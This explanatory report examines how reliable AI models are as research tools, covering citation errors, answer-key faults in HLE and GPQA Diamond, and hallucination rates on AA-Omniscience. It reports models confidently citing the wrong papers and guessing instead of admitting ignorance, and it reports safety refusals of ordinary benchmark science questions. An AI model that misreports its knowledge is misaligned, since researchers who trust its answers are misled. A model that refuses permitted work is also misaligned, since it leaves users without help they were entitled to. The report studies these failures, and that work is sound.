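# Measuring how reliable AI models are as research tools: facts, sources and citations beyond expert benchmarks

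## What does a researcher need from an AI model that an expert benchmark does not test?

Researchers use large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, to find literature, summarize it and check facts. The usual evidence of a model's specialist knowledge is its score on an *expert benchmark*, a fixed set of specialist-level questions with an answer key. The score is the share of questions the model answers correctly, and the best models now outscore human specialists on some of these tests. These scores are good evidence of specialist knowledge but much weaker evidence about whether a model's output can go into a paper, which needs real sources that contain what the text attributes to them.

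*OpenBioRQ* (Jeong, 2026) gives an example from an audit of three models whose weights anyone can download (GLM-5.1, Qwen3.6 and DeepSeek-V4). Asked about the long-term safety of mRNA vaccines, a model wrote that efficacy against symptomatic COVID-19 had stayed at about 91%. This is roughly correct, and the model named the right clinical trial. But it cited a PMID, the number that identifies an article in PubMed, the main index of biomedical papers, that belongs to a real eye study with no mention of vaccines.

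An examiner with "about 91%" in the answer key would have given the model full marks. But a researcher who copied the sentence and its reference into a manuscript would be citing an ophthalmology paper as evidence about a vaccine. Jeong suspects, but has not tested, that this kind of error may do more harm than an invented reference, because people are more likely to trust a link that opens.

### How expert benchmarks work

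GPQA Diamond consists of 198 graduate-level multiple-choice science questions, the hardest part of a larger set called GPQA. According to *GPQA Diamond Benchmark*, a results page from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests new models, experts with PhDs scored 65% and skilled non-experts scored 34%, even though the non-experts could search the web. Artificial Analysis does not specify whether these people answered the 198 Diamond questions or the whole of GPQA. Each question has four options, so blind guessing would score 25%, and web access evidently helped the non-experts little. In the autumn of 2026, the top model on the page was OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, with 96.3%. Scores this close to 100% can hardly separate one strong model from another, and in September Artificial Analysis (2026) dropped GPQA Diamond from its composite index as saturated.

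The Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, and the data company Scale AI built a harder test, Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), because older ones had become too easy for AI models. The test, described in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (*Nature*, 2026), has 2,500 questions from nearly 1,000 contributors. The questions cover more than a hundred subjects, and 41% are in mathematics. About a quarter are multiple-choice, and the rest require a short exact answer, such as a number or a name. For one ecology question, the model must give the number of paired tendons supported by a small paired bone embedded in hummingbirds' tail muscles.

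The benchmark's makers selected questions for difficulty. Contributors first tested each question on several leading models, and it went forward only if the models failed it or, for multiple choice, did worse on average than chance. More than 70,000 attempts yielded about 13,000 questions. Reviewers with graduate degrees then refined and graded these, and organizers and experts approved the final set. The rules excluded open-ended questions and matters of interpretation.

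The team also excluded questions that a search engine could easily answer. Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam*, the page with the test's official leaderboard, describes the process. The team flagged a question as potentially searchable if a model with search tools got it right and a model without them got it wrong. People then checked each flagged question by hand and removed those whose answers were easy to find on the web.

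In its standard form, HLE is a *closed-book test*, in which the model answers from memory, without search or documents. A second model extracts the final answer and compares it with the key, accepting equivalent formats such as a decimal in place of a fraction. Scores have risen quickly. The *Nature* paper reports 2.7% for GPT-4o and 8.0% for OpenAI's o1; Artificial Analysis' *Humanity's Last Exam Benchmark* listed Claude Opus 5.5 at 61.4% and Claude Fable 5.1 at 59.1% in autumn 2026. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports 74.2% for that model and 57.2% for GPT-6 Astra on a version that allows tools.

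### What research use requires

The unit that matters in research is the *claim*, a single checkable statement in a model's output. A claim can go wrong in several independent ways.

*Existence* is whether a cited source is real, though a reference can also be partly wrong. *CiteCheck* (2026), which presents a method for catching false references in scientific text, separates exact matches from minor errors (a misspelled author, a year off by one or two) and major errors. Major errors are references to papers that nobody can find, and references whose description fits one paper but whose identifier leads to another. Checking only whether a link opens will therefore find fewer bad references than comparing every field.

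*Support* is whether the cited source says what the claim attributes to it. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) scores each citation on whether the link works, whether the page is on the same topic as the claim, and whether it backs the specific facts, numbers and dates. For the commercial models tested, the links nearly always worked and the pages were usually on topic, but only 39–77% of citations, depending on the model, backed the specific details.

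*Truth* is whether the claim is correct, whether or not the cited source supports it. The claim in the vaccine example was true but unsupported by its source, a problem that existed long before language models. *How Are Citations Wrong?* (2026) classifies real miscitations from the published literature. In one example, a paper cited a study for the link between body-mass index and cancer. The link is well established, but the cited study did not examine it.

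A claim can also be false even when the cited source supports it. Suppose a model writes that the best AI systems answer only about a quarter of HLE correctly, and cites the *Nature* paper. The paper supports this, since the highest score in its comparison is GPT-5's 25.3%, but Claude Opus 5.5 has since reached 61.4%. Other sources were doubtful from the start. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) mentions A-Lab, a robotic laboratory that reportedly synthesized dozens of inorganic compounds, and whose identification of its products later came under scrutiny. If a model repeats the original success and cites the original article, the citation fully supports the claim, but the claim's truth is still in question. Training a model on a wide range of text does not help much, because errors in the data reappear in the output, as *Trust, truth and transparency* notes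 in a study of AI-generated surgical information.

Even when a claim is true, a researcher needs the cited paper to support it, mostly because the researcher does not yet know that the claim is true. The researcher uses the citation to find out, and a citation to the wrong paper makes that impossible.

*Completeness* is whether an answer includes the facts and caveats that matter to the question. Checking each claim separately won't reveal an omission. One of Jeong's test questions is whether treatments aimed at the glymphatic system, the brain's waste-clearance pathway, could prevent or slow Alzheimer's disease. A model could describe promising preclinical work accurately, with proper citations, and still mislead the reader by omitting that no treatment aimed specifically at this system has entered a clinical trial for the disease. Jeong's grading checklist therefore requires the answer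 to state this, along with the main mechanism and the candidate drugs.

*Abstention* is declining to answer, or saying that one does not know. Researchers constantly face questions that the literature has not settled. Jeong built a benchmark from 12,553 such questions in biomedicine. A good answer to one of them lays out what is known and makes clear where the evidence stops. Abstention is useful only when the evidence is lacking, and a researcher gains nothing from an "I don't know" given without a search. On a set of 525 questions from research-priority lists, GLM-5.1 left 69% unattempted, and on 65% it did not search any of the databases available to it.

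### Retrieval, deep research agents and model judges

Few researchers rely on a model's memory alone. The standard remedy for gaps in that memory is *retrieval*, in which software finds relevant documents and gives them to the model along with the question. *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking* describes the most common setup. The software splits the source texts into chunks, turns each chunk into a list of numbers so that passages with similar meaning get similar numbers, and fetches the chunks whose numbers are closest to the question's. Retrieval improves a model's answers and lets it use texts newer than its training data, but the answers can still contain false statements.

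A *deep research agent* is an AI system that runs many searches and writes a report with citations. According to *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026), the agent writes a query, reads the results, identifies what is still missing, searches again, and finally combines what it has found into several pages of text. Google released such a product in late 2024, and OpenAI followed in February 2025. One report may draw on hundreds of web pages, more than most readers will open.

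Most evaluators also can't check this much by hand, so they use a *model judge*, a language model that grades another model's output. In the test by Onweller and colleagues, the judge receives a claim and the text of the page cited for it. The judge returns 1 if the page supports the facts and 0 if the page contradicts them, omits them or leaves them uncertain. HLE also uses a model judge, but for the far easier task of checking a short answer against the correct one.

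Model judges are known to sometimes favor an answer because of its position in a comparison, because it is long, or because it resembles their own writing. Onweller and colleagues reviewed 50 to 100 of the judge's verdicts by hand to align it with human judgment. Jeong changed the judges' instructions. When two model judges scored answers on loose, general qualities, their scores had a rank correlation of only 0.35 (1 would mean identical rankings). When both used the same checklist, written for the question in advance, the correlation rose to 0.82. The checklist makes grading more consistent, but two judges can agree and both be wrong, and the comparison with medical experts has not been done yet.

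### What an exam score can reveal

Of these properties, a benchmark score most directly measures truth. If the answer key is right, the score is the share of hard questions the model answered correctly, though HLE's key has errors. The score covers only questions with a short, settled answer, and it depends only on the model's final answer, so a model that reasons badly but reaches the right answer still gets credit. HLE encouraged contributors to change a question, for instance by adding answer options, when a model got it right through faulty reasoning.

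The score does not directly measure whether a model's sources exist or support its claims, because the model does not have to give a source. HLE's filter against searchable questions makes the test even less like research. It removed questions where looking something up turned a wrong answer into a right one, and looking things up is a large part of what researchers want a model for. A model that can use tools, as in Anthropic's 74.2% result, may well consult documents, but the grade still depends on the final answer and not on whether any document backs it. The score also does not measure completeness, because an answer that is a single number or name leaves no room for caveats.

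Counting only correct answers penalizes abstention. If a model has probability *p* of getting a question right, an attempt earns *p* points on average and "I don't know" earns zero, so attempting every question gives the best expected score, however small *p* is. The score also doesn't distinguish refusals from mistakes. When the testing company Vals AI ran Claude Fable 5 on GPQA Diamond, another model answered the questions it refused, and the result was 93.18%. With refusals counted as failures, it was 55.56%, according to *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*. Anthropic's safety restrictions caused those refusals, not doubt about the answers, but an honest admission of ignorance would be scored the same way.

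HLE also reports a calibration error, which comes closer to measuring what a researcher needs. The model states its confidence in each answer, from 0 to 100%, and the calibration error is roughly the typical gap between that confidence and its actual accuracy. A model that always claims 90% confidence and is right half the time has an error of 40 points. In the *Nature* paper, GPT-4o's error was 89 points and GPT-5's was 50. On Scale Labs' leaderboard, the first-placed model has an accuracy of 54.8% and a calibration error of 39, while the runner-up has an accuracy of 46.5% and an error of 20. The runner-up may be the more useful of the two for a researcher deciding which answers to double-check. But a model that judges its confidence well when asked may still not hold back unprompted when it lacks evidence.

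According to "Humanity's Last Exam", a high score on the benchmark (HLE) would demonstrate expert-level performance on closed-ended, verifiable questions, but "it would not alone suggest autonomous research capabilities", because the exam consists of structured academic problems rather than open-ended research.

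## How accurate are the expert benchmarks themselves?

An error in a benchmark's answer key penalizes models that answer correctly and rewards models that make the same mistake. Such errors are hard to find in HLE because few people can solve its questions. According to *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*, reviewers did not have to verify each solution in full and mainly checked whether a question followed the guidelines. After the first release, the organizers invited the public to report errors through a bug bounty and checked each report by hand.

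### The FutureHouse audit

FutureHouse, which builds AI agents for searching the scientific literature, noticed answers that looked wrong while testing an agent on HLE's biology and chemistry questions. In July 2025 it published an audit of the 321 text-only questions in those subjects. It used its open-source agent Crow and independent specialists to compare the official answers with peer-reviewed literature (Ríos, *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam*, 2025). The literature directly contradicted 29% of the answers (plus or minus 3.7 points), or roughly 93 questions, and supported about 50%. For the remaining 20% or so, the verdict depended on interpretation.

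One of the disputed questions asks how long a single-dose ampule remains usable after being punctured in a sterile environment. The answer key lists one hour. FutureHouse and an outside expert say that, under the US pharmacy standard, the one-hour limit applies to vials and pharmacists should use an ampule immediately. FutureHouse suspects that the error came from a misleading set of slides, which AI research tools also tend to find. A model would therefore score higher by trusting the slides than by reading the standard carefully.

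Another question is which noble gas was the rarest on Earth in 2002, as a share of all terrestrial matter. The answer key lists oganesson, but physicists have made only five atoms of it. Chemists predict that it would be a solid, and published figures for the noble gases on Earth don't include it.

A conflict with the literature does not prove that the answer key is wrong, since papers can be mistaken and a search agent can misread them. But the HLE team also found an expert disagreement rate of about 18% when it reviewed a set of biology, chemistry and health questions. When the team counted a question as disputed if even one expert dissented, the rate rose to 25%, close to FutureHouse's figure.

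For the whole public set, the team estimates 15.4%. The estimate comes from two audits of 200 questions each, with corrections made in between. Students from top US universities solved the questions in full, and when a student flagged an error, the organizers, the student and the question's author discussed it until they agreed. This procedure can keep a sound question that an outsider has misunderstood, but it also gives a say to the author, who has a stake in keeping the question.

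The *Nature* paper gives three reasons why outside reviewers may see errors where there are none. Sometimes only one reviewer knew the decades-old paper that settled the matter. Some answers come from contributors' own experiments, which a literature search won't find. And some multiple-choice questions ask only for the most plausible of the options listed.

The last point may justify the answer "nectar" to a question about what adult snakeflies eat. FutureHouse found no good evidence that they eat nectar, but several of the other options involve species from New Zealand, where there are no snakeflies. The same point does not apply to the ampule question, which has no options. Answers from unpublished experiments may well be right, but a researcher could not check them either.

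FutureHouse released a smaller set of vetted questions, The Decoder reported in *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. The HLE team announced HLE-Rolling, which it will update regularly with corrections and new questions. The team wants researchers to be able to switch to it when models reach the original's "noise ceiling", the score above which errors in the answer key hide further progress.

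### Why a difficulty filter collects faulty questions

Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) accepted only questions that leading models failed. A model is also marked as failing when its answer is correct but the answer key is wrong. The filter therefore removes sound questions that models can solve and keeps nearly all the faulty ones.

Suppose contributors write 1,000 questions, and the answer key is wrong for 5% of them. Models match the key on 80% of the correctly keyed questions and on none of the rest.

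| | Sound key | Wrong key | Share with a wrong key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the filter | 950 | 50 | 5% |
| Removed by the filter | 760 | 0 | 0% |
| After the filter | 190 | 50 | 21% |

The filter, which removes questions that models answer correctly, has thrown out three-quarters of the questions but none of the faulty ones. In general, if a share *e* of the candidates have a wrong answer key and models solve a share *p* of the sound ones, the faulty share after filtering is *e* / (*e* + (1 − *e*)(1 − *p*)). This share grows as models improve. If 5% of the candidates were faulty, the faulty share after filtering would be 34% with models that solve 90% of the sound questions, and just over half with models that solve 95%.

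HLE's figures suggest an effect of about this size. In some 13,000 of more than 70,000 attempts, or 19%, the models failed to give the contributor's answer, so the question passed the filter. If all the faulty questions passed, the filter multiplied their share by about five, and an initial error rate of 3% would have become 16%. This is a rough calculation, because contributors could revise a question and try again, and expert review later removed many of the 13,000. The filter can also catch a faulty question, when models match the wrong answer key by a lucky guess or because they make the same mistake as the contributor.

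The organizers offered $5,000 for each of the top 50 questions and $500 for each of the next 500, and only questions that the models failed to answer correctly were eligible. FutureHouse thinks these incentives led to many of the trick questions it found.

### Repairing the exam: HLE-Verified

In *HLE-Verified* (February 2026), Zhai, Wang and colleagues went through all 2,500 HLE questions. They work at Alibaba, whose Qwen models compete on HLE. Their project had two stages.

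In the first stage, outside specialists judged the question, the answer and the written solution separately. Several leading models also made eight attempts at each question, to show where they persistently disagreed with the answer key. Alibaba's own experts then accepted 668 questions unchanged, having found nothing wrong with their wording or answers.

In the second stage, two independent teams of experts proposed repairs to questions that looked fixable, without changing what each question was meant to test. Models suggested further repairs, and the in-house experts chose or combined the proposals, producing 1,143 revised questions. The remaining 689 are labeled "uncertain" because the experts disagreed or lacked the knowledge or sources to decide.

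The number of sound questions was probably higher than 668, or 27%, because some of the revisions changed only the written solution, which does not affect scores, and an uncertain question may be perfectly good. The checkers could not settle most of the doubtful cases in physics, engineering and the humanities, but they had not found them to be wrong.

Zhai and colleagues sort the defects into 19 classes: five for questions, ten for solutions and four for answers. A question can be ambiguous, rest on a false premise, omit necessary information, contradict accepted theory, or contain notation that changes its meaning. An answer can be wrong, incomplete, too vague to check, or garbled in its formatting. Wrong answers were by far the most common answer defect, ranging from about 70% of answer defects in chemistry to 97% in biology and medicine. The answer key for one medical question placed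 the cause of a complete oculomotor palsy (paralysis of one of the nerves that move the eye) in the wrong part of the brainstem.

Some repairs are debatable. One changed the answer to a question about speculative decoding, a technique in which one model drafts text and a second accepts or rejects each piece. The question was what acceptance rate to expect when the same model does both jobs. The original answer was "less than 1", because graphics chips produce slightly different numbers in the two roles. Zhai and colleagues changed it to exactly 1. This is right in theory, since the probability of acceptance is the smaller of 1 and the ratio of the two models' probabilities, and that ratio is 1 when the models are identical. But the contributor may have been describing what engineers see on real hardware.

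The team then tested eight models on the text-only questions before and after repair, averaging five runs. The table below is based on the team's results table, which covers seven of those models. The last two columns cover only questions where the team had changed the wording or the answer.

| Model | All questions, original | All questions, repaired | Changed questions, original | Changed questions, repaired |
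|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% | 48.2% | 19.0% | 48.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0% | 46.8% | 20.0% | 50.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% | 43.3% | 14.4% | 52.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.0% | 38.8% | 14.2% | 48.2% |
| Qwen3-Max-Thinking | 30.0% | 38.2% | 14.2% | 48.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.9% | 36.4% | 7.9% | 47.5% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 19.9% | 29.0% | 8.3% | 43.1% |

Zhai and colleagues report an average gain of 7 to 10 points overall and 30 to 40 points on the questions that had been wrong. For most of the models, the overall gain is about 26% of the gain on the changed questions, which implies that about a quarter of the text-only questions had faulty wording or a faulty answer. This is close to FutureHouse's 29% for biology and chemistry.

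On the changed questions, the gap between GPT-5.2's stated confidence and its accuracy also fell, from 63 points to 28. So some of the models' apparent overconfidence on HLE came from confident, correct answers that were marked wrong.

After repair, most of the models did better on the changed questions than on the exam as a whole; Grok 4.1 Fast scored 43% on them and 29% overall. The selection effect predicts this, because many of these questions were never especially hard and got through the filter only because the key was wrong. Another possible explanation is that the repaired key moved toward answers that models tend to give, since models helped to flag suspect questions and propose new answers. Human experts made the final decisions, which reduces this problem but doesn't eliminate it. A cleaner test would have separate experts write new answers without seeing any model's output.

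The repairs broke one tie but otherwise left the seven models in the table in the same order. Some of the gaps narrowed, with DeepSeek-V3.2 going from 5.1 points behind Qwen3-Max-Thinking to 1.8 behind. The original HLE scores therefore seem to have been more reliable for ranking the models than for measuring how much each one knew.

### HLE-Diamond and the limits of a high score

Artificial Analysis now uses a smaller set, HLE-Diamond, in its composite index. Its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes 1,000 questions, some with images, half testing reasoning and half testing knowledge. The model gets one attempt at each question, without tools, and gives a free-form answer. The score makes up 10% of version 5.0.1 of the index.

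With fewer questions, chance plays a larger part in the score. The usual measure of this is the standard error, √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), where *p* is the score and *n* the number of questions. It describes how much the score would typically vary with a different set of similar questions. At a score of 61%, the standard error is 1.0 point with 2,500 questions and 1.5 points with 1,000. This small increase in random error is worth accepting if the smaller set has a more accurate answer key, because adding questions doesn't correct the errors in a key that is wrong 15% of the time.

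Chance matters more on GPQA Diamond, which has only 198 questions. At a score of 93%, the standard error is √(0.93 × 0.07 / 198), or about 1.8 points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 89.4% to 96.6%. GPT-6 Astra's 96.3%, the top score in autumn 2026, falls inside that interval. The benchmark is *saturated*, meaning that the best models score so close to the maximum that the differences between them are within sampling error. Repeated runs don't solve this, because they average out a model's inconsistency but still use the same 198 questions.

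Comparing two models question by question is a more sensitive test than comparing their totals, but the gap between 93% and 96.3% is only six or seven questions, and a few faulty answer keys could account for much of it. According to LabIndex, a site that collects benchmark results, the research organization Epoch AI estimates that 5–10% of GPQA Diamond's questions are invalid, which would be 10 to 20 questions. GPT-6 Astra missed about seven, so if the estimate is right, it must have matched the key on some of the invalid questions, either by luck, because it had seen the answers in training, or because the key was one of several defensible answers.

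HLE's ceiling is lower. If its answer key were wrong on all 15.4% of the questions that experts dispute, a model that answered everything correctly would score about 85%. Claude Fable 5.2 scores 74.2% with tools, within 11 points of that ceiling. The true ceiling is probably somewhat higher, because the key is right on some of the disputed questions.

HLE may also be less precise for strong models than its size suggests. In *Dimensionality and Measurement Precision in HLE's Multiple-Choice Subset*, Sharma, Nadela and Matteson analyzed the answers of 29 models to 513 text-only questions. They used item response theory, a method from educational testing that jointly estimates each model's ability, each question's difficulty, and how well each question separates strong models from weak ones. The questions measured ability most precisely for models near the middle of the group and much less precisely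 for the strongest. The estimates for individual questions are rough because the study included only 29 models, but the pattern is a reason to be cautious about small score differences between top models.

On 85 of the 513 questions, none of the 29 models gave the official answer. Sharma and colleagues attribute this to extreme difficulty, but difficulty alone is an odd explanation for a multiple-choice test. If 29 models guessed independently among five options, they would all miss a given question only about 0.15% of the time. Real models make similar mistakes, so the true chance is higher, but something was steering them away from the official answer on these questions. It could be a tempting wrong option or an error in the answer key, and HLE's filter selects for both.

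Scale Labs groups models on its HLE leaderboard when their scores do not differ significantly, to avoid overreading small gaps. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tests consistency with simple questions in families of four closely related prompts. In November 2026, the top five models got 96–98% of single attempts right, but they answered whole families correctly only 85.8% of the time on average, with a range from 80.5% to 92.4%. Much of this drop is expected, since a model with a 97% chance of answering each prompt correctly would get all four right about 89% of the time if its errors were independent. At the same accuracy per claim, a research report would be less likely to be entirely correct, because it contains far more than four claims.

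### Do developers report their scores accurately?

Model developers usually run these benchmarks themselves and have a reason to publish flattering results. To check for exaggeration, Epoch AI ran GPQA Diamond on eight models released between 2023 and 2025, one from each developer, and compared its results with the published scores. OpenAI reported 85.7% for GPT-5, and Epoch measured 84.5%. For Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 the figures were 74.9% and 73.2%, and for xAI's Grok 4 they were 87.5% and 87%. The largest gap, for Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, was 2.8 percentage points. None of the differences was statistically significant, and Epoch concluded that systematic exaggeration is rare.

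This is good evidence that the published scores on this benchmark are not greatly exaggerated. Epoch's standard errors were 2.0 to 3.2 points, so its test could not detect gaps smaller than about four to six points. For the seven models whose developers published their own scores (Mistral's came from a third party), the published score was higher by 1.1 points on average, which could easily be chance. The comparison covers only each developer's best model among those Epoch had tested, and all of these models are now at least a year old. It also cannot reveal errors in the answer key, because Epoch and the developers used the same one.

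## Do models that know more also make fewer false statements?

The most knowledgeable models of late 2026 make far fewer false statements than the leading models of a year earlier. Among models of the same date, however, the more knowledgeable one often does not make fewer false statements. GPQA Diamond and HLE cannot show this because they score both a wrong answer and "I don't know" as zero. AA-Omniscience, a benchmark Artificial Analysis published in November 2025, counts the two separately.

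### How AA-Omniscience works

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes a closed-book test of 6,000 short factual questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science, engineering and mathematics. An automated agent built on GPT-5 wrote the questions from authoritative publications, then revised or discarded the weak ones. For example, the question "Which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law?" has many possible answers, so the agent narrowed it to a Privy Council case decided in 2020. It discarded a question about when the Python 3.13 documentation was last modified, because the date gives no information about Python itself.

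The model is instructed to give only the answer, and is told that saying it doesn't know, or needs more context or tools, is better than giving a wrong answer. A second model then puts each response into one of four classes. For a question about the heating value of coal coke, in million Btu per short ton to one decimal place, "24.8" is *correct*, "25" is *partially correct*, "28.0" is *incorrect*, and a reply that the model isn't certain without a reference table is *not attempted*. A hedged guess also counts as not attempted. If a model says it doesn't know who proposed a certain thought experiment but that it could have been Alvin Goldman or Carl Ginet, it gets no credit for Ginet (the right answer) and no penalty for Goldman.

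Let *c*, *p*, *i* and *a* be the numbers of correct, partially correct, incorrect and unattempted questions. The benchmark has three main measures:

- Accuracy = *c* / (*c* + *p* + *i* + *a*)
- Net score = 100 × (*c* − *i*) / (*c* + *p* + *i* + *a*)
- Hallucination rate = *i* / (*p* + *i* + *a*)

The net score, originally called the Omniscience Index, runs from −100 to 100. At zero, a model gives as many wrong answers as right ones. The hallucination rate is the share of questions that the model answers wrongly, out of all those it doesn't answer correctly.

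People often misread this last measure. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*, a news article from DeepLearning.AI, gives Google's Gemini 3 Pro an accuracy of 54% and a hallucination rate of 88%, and describes the rate as a share of all answers. The two figures can't both be shares of all answers, because they add up to 142%. Gemini 3 Pro gave wrong answers to 88% of the 46% of questions it did not get right, or about 40% of all questions.

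### Results from November 2025 to December 2026

At launch, only three of 36 models had a net score above zero. Grok 4 and GPT-5 had the highest accuracy, 39%, but their hallucination rates were 64% and 81%. Claude Opus 4.1 had slightly lower accuracy, 36%, but the highest net score, 4.8, because it guessed less often.

The table below compares these models with later ones. The two columns of wrong answers are calculated from the published accuracy, net scores and hallucination rates. The last column shows the share of answers that were wrong, leaving out partial answers and abstentions, and is the closest to what a user experiences.

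| Model | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Net score | Wrong, of all questions | Wrong, of right and wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 16% | 26% | −6 | 22% | 58% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 36% | 48% | 5 | 31% | 46% |
| GPT-5 (high) | 39% | 81% | −10 | 49% | 56% |
| Grok 4 | 39% | 64% | just above 0 | 39% | 50% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 54% | 88% | 13 | 40% | 43% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 67% | 73% | 43 | 24% | 26% |
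| Claude Fable 5.2 (new version of the test) | 79% | about 57% | 67 | 12% | 13% |

In November 2025, a model's general capability was a poor guide to its net score on AA-Omniscience. Jackson and colleagues compared the net scores with Artificial Analysis' composite index, which then included both GPQA Diamond and HLE. MiniMax M2 and gpt-oss-120b did well on the index but badly on AA-Omniscience because they guessed so often. Meta's older Llama 3.1 405B trailed the leading models on most tests but beat several of them on AA-Omniscience. Among models with downloadable weights, larger ones knew more facts but did not consistently have lower hallucination rates.

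Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025) reported that no model led in every field. Claude Opus 4.1 had the best net score in law, software engineering, and the humanities and social sciences, GPT-5.1 in business, and Grok 4 in health and in science, engineering and mathematics. So medical and legal researchers had reason to choose different models.

The same comparison with the composite index would mean less today, because AA-Omniscience now makes up 15% of the index. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* lists that model first on the index with 65 points, some of which come from AA-Omniscience, the test the index would be used to predict.

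In October 2026 Artificial Analysis replaced the benchmark with version 1.1, which has 3,000 questions. It removed the 600 questions it had published and those that most models could answer, corrected ambiguous or faulty questions, and added new ones. Scores on the two versions are not directly comparable. Most models score lower on the new version, so comparing old scores with new ones probably understates recent progress.

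In December 2026, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* ranked Claude Fable 5.2 first on both net score (67) and accuracy (79%). The net score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so the model answered 12% of the questions wrongly. It failed to give the correct answer to 21%, so its hallucination rate, the share of those failures that were wrong answers, was about 57% (between 51% and 63%, because both published figures are rounded). Even the leading model, then, usually gives a wrong answer when it doesn't know the right one, despite an explicit instruction to admit this.

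The gaps between the top three scores are small and could be due to chance. Fable 5.2 came first with a net score of 67 points, and the same model at lower effort settings came second and third with 65 and 64. The standard error of the net score is √((*c* + *i* − (*c* − *i*)²)/*n*), where *c* and *i* are the shares of the *n* questions answered correctly and incorrectly. For the top score this is √((0.91 − 0.67²)/3,000), or about 1.2 points.

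Fable's results also include some answers from other models, because Anthropic's software passes questions it flags as a safety risk to another Claude model. When Artificial Analysis (2026) tested Claude Fable 5 in June, this happened in about 8% of tasks across its whole index, mostly on scientific questions. Users get the same mixture, so the score is still relevant to them, but it does not measure Fable alone.

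The answer key may also contain errors. Like HLE, AA-Omniscience selects difficult questions by testing them on leading models, which tends to retain questions whose key is wrong. A model that answers such a question correctly loses a point instead of gaining one. If 3% of the questions had a wrong key and Fable 5.2 had answered all of those correctly, its true share of wrong answers would be 9% and its hallucination rate 9/18, or 50%. Artificial Analysis has corrected some faulty questions but has not published an estimate of how many remain.

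### Why the best net score and the lowest hallucination rate belong to different models

Two of Google's models, Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon, have the lowest hallucination rate on version 1.1, at 4%. Carbon therefore gives a wrong answer to at most about 4% of all questions, a third of Fable's figure. It is more cautious than Fable but also gives fewer correct answers. Its net score is at most 64, the score of the third-placed entry. With a 4% hallucination rate, that limits its accuracy to about 65%, at least 13 points below Fable's.

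Caution alone can produce such differences. Imagine a model that faces 100 questions. It is certain of 60 answers, and all of them are right. For another 20 it has a candidate answer with a 60% chance of being right, and for the last 20 a candidate with a 20% chance. The model knows these chances. Its scores depend on when it chooses to answer:

| Policy | Correct | Wrong | Not attempted | Net score | Hallucination rate |
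|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers everything | 76 | 24 | 0 | 52 | 100% |
| Answers when more likely right than wrong | 72 | 8 | 20 | 64 | 29% |
| Answers only when certain | 60 | 0 | 40 | 60 | 0% |

The model's knowledge is the same in every row, but the best policy depends on the measure. Answering every question gives the highest accuracy, answering only when the answer is more likely to be right than wrong gives the highest net score, and answering only when certain gives the lowest hallucination rate.

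A model that can answer few questions correctly can also get a low hallucination rate if it declines the rest. MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model with about a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training), had the lowest rate on an earlier Artificial Analysis leaderboard, at 1%. A model that refused every question would have a rate of 0% and a net score of zero, which would have put it fourth out of 36 in November 2025. In practice, the most cautious model still attempted 42% of the questions. Jackson and colleagues point out that a cautious small model can be useful when it has search tools, because it will recognize when to use them.

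The hallucination rate also has a less obvious weakness. Its denominator is the number of questions a model fails to answer correctly, which shrinks as the model learns more, leaving the hardest questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 gave wrong answers to nearly the same share of all questions, 22% and 24%. Their hallucination rates were 26% and 73%, because Haiku failed to answer 84% of the questions correctly and Fable only 33%. But Haiku gave more wrong answers than right ones, while about three-quarters of Fable's answers were right. Haiku therefore had the lower hallucination rate even though a user had less reason to believe the answers it gave.

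Comparing successive versions of a model helps separate knowledge from caution. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Claude Fable 5.1 had an accuracy of 67.2%, up from 65.4% for Fable 5, but a hallucination rate of 72.6%, up from 63.6%. As shares of all questions, correct and wrong answers each rose by 1.8 points, so the net score did not change. The newer model had at least as much knowledge as its predecessor but guessed more often. Claude Opus 5's hallucination rate similarly rose to 50% because it answers more often when it is unsure, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5*.

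Gemini 3 Pro took the lead in late 2025 with a net score of 13, mainly because of its accuracy, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. Its successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had a hallucination rate 38 points lower, according to The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*, which puts it at about 50%. By June 2026 Gemini 3.1 Pro's net score was 33, which together with that rate implies an accuracy of about 55%, almost the same as Gemini 3 Pro's. So nearly all of the 20-point gain came from declining to answer more often instead of guessing. Developers can evidently change how often a model guesses without changing its accuracy much.

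### Does right-or-wrong grading teach models to guess?

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025, with a later journal version), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues at OpenAI and the Georgia Institute of Technology blame the guessing largely on benchmarks. They argue that part of the problem begins in the first stage of training, when a model learns to predict text. Some facts, such as the birthdays of obscure people, follow no pattern, and a model has little to learn them from if they appear only once in its training text. If a fifth of the birthdays in that text appear exactly once, the researchers expect the model at this stage to get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong.

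Later training could teach the model to say when it doesn't know. Kalai and colleagues argue that developers have little reason to teach this as long as the leading benchmarks reward guessing. Of the ten widely used benchmarks they examined, including GPQA and HLE, nine gave no credit for "I don't know".

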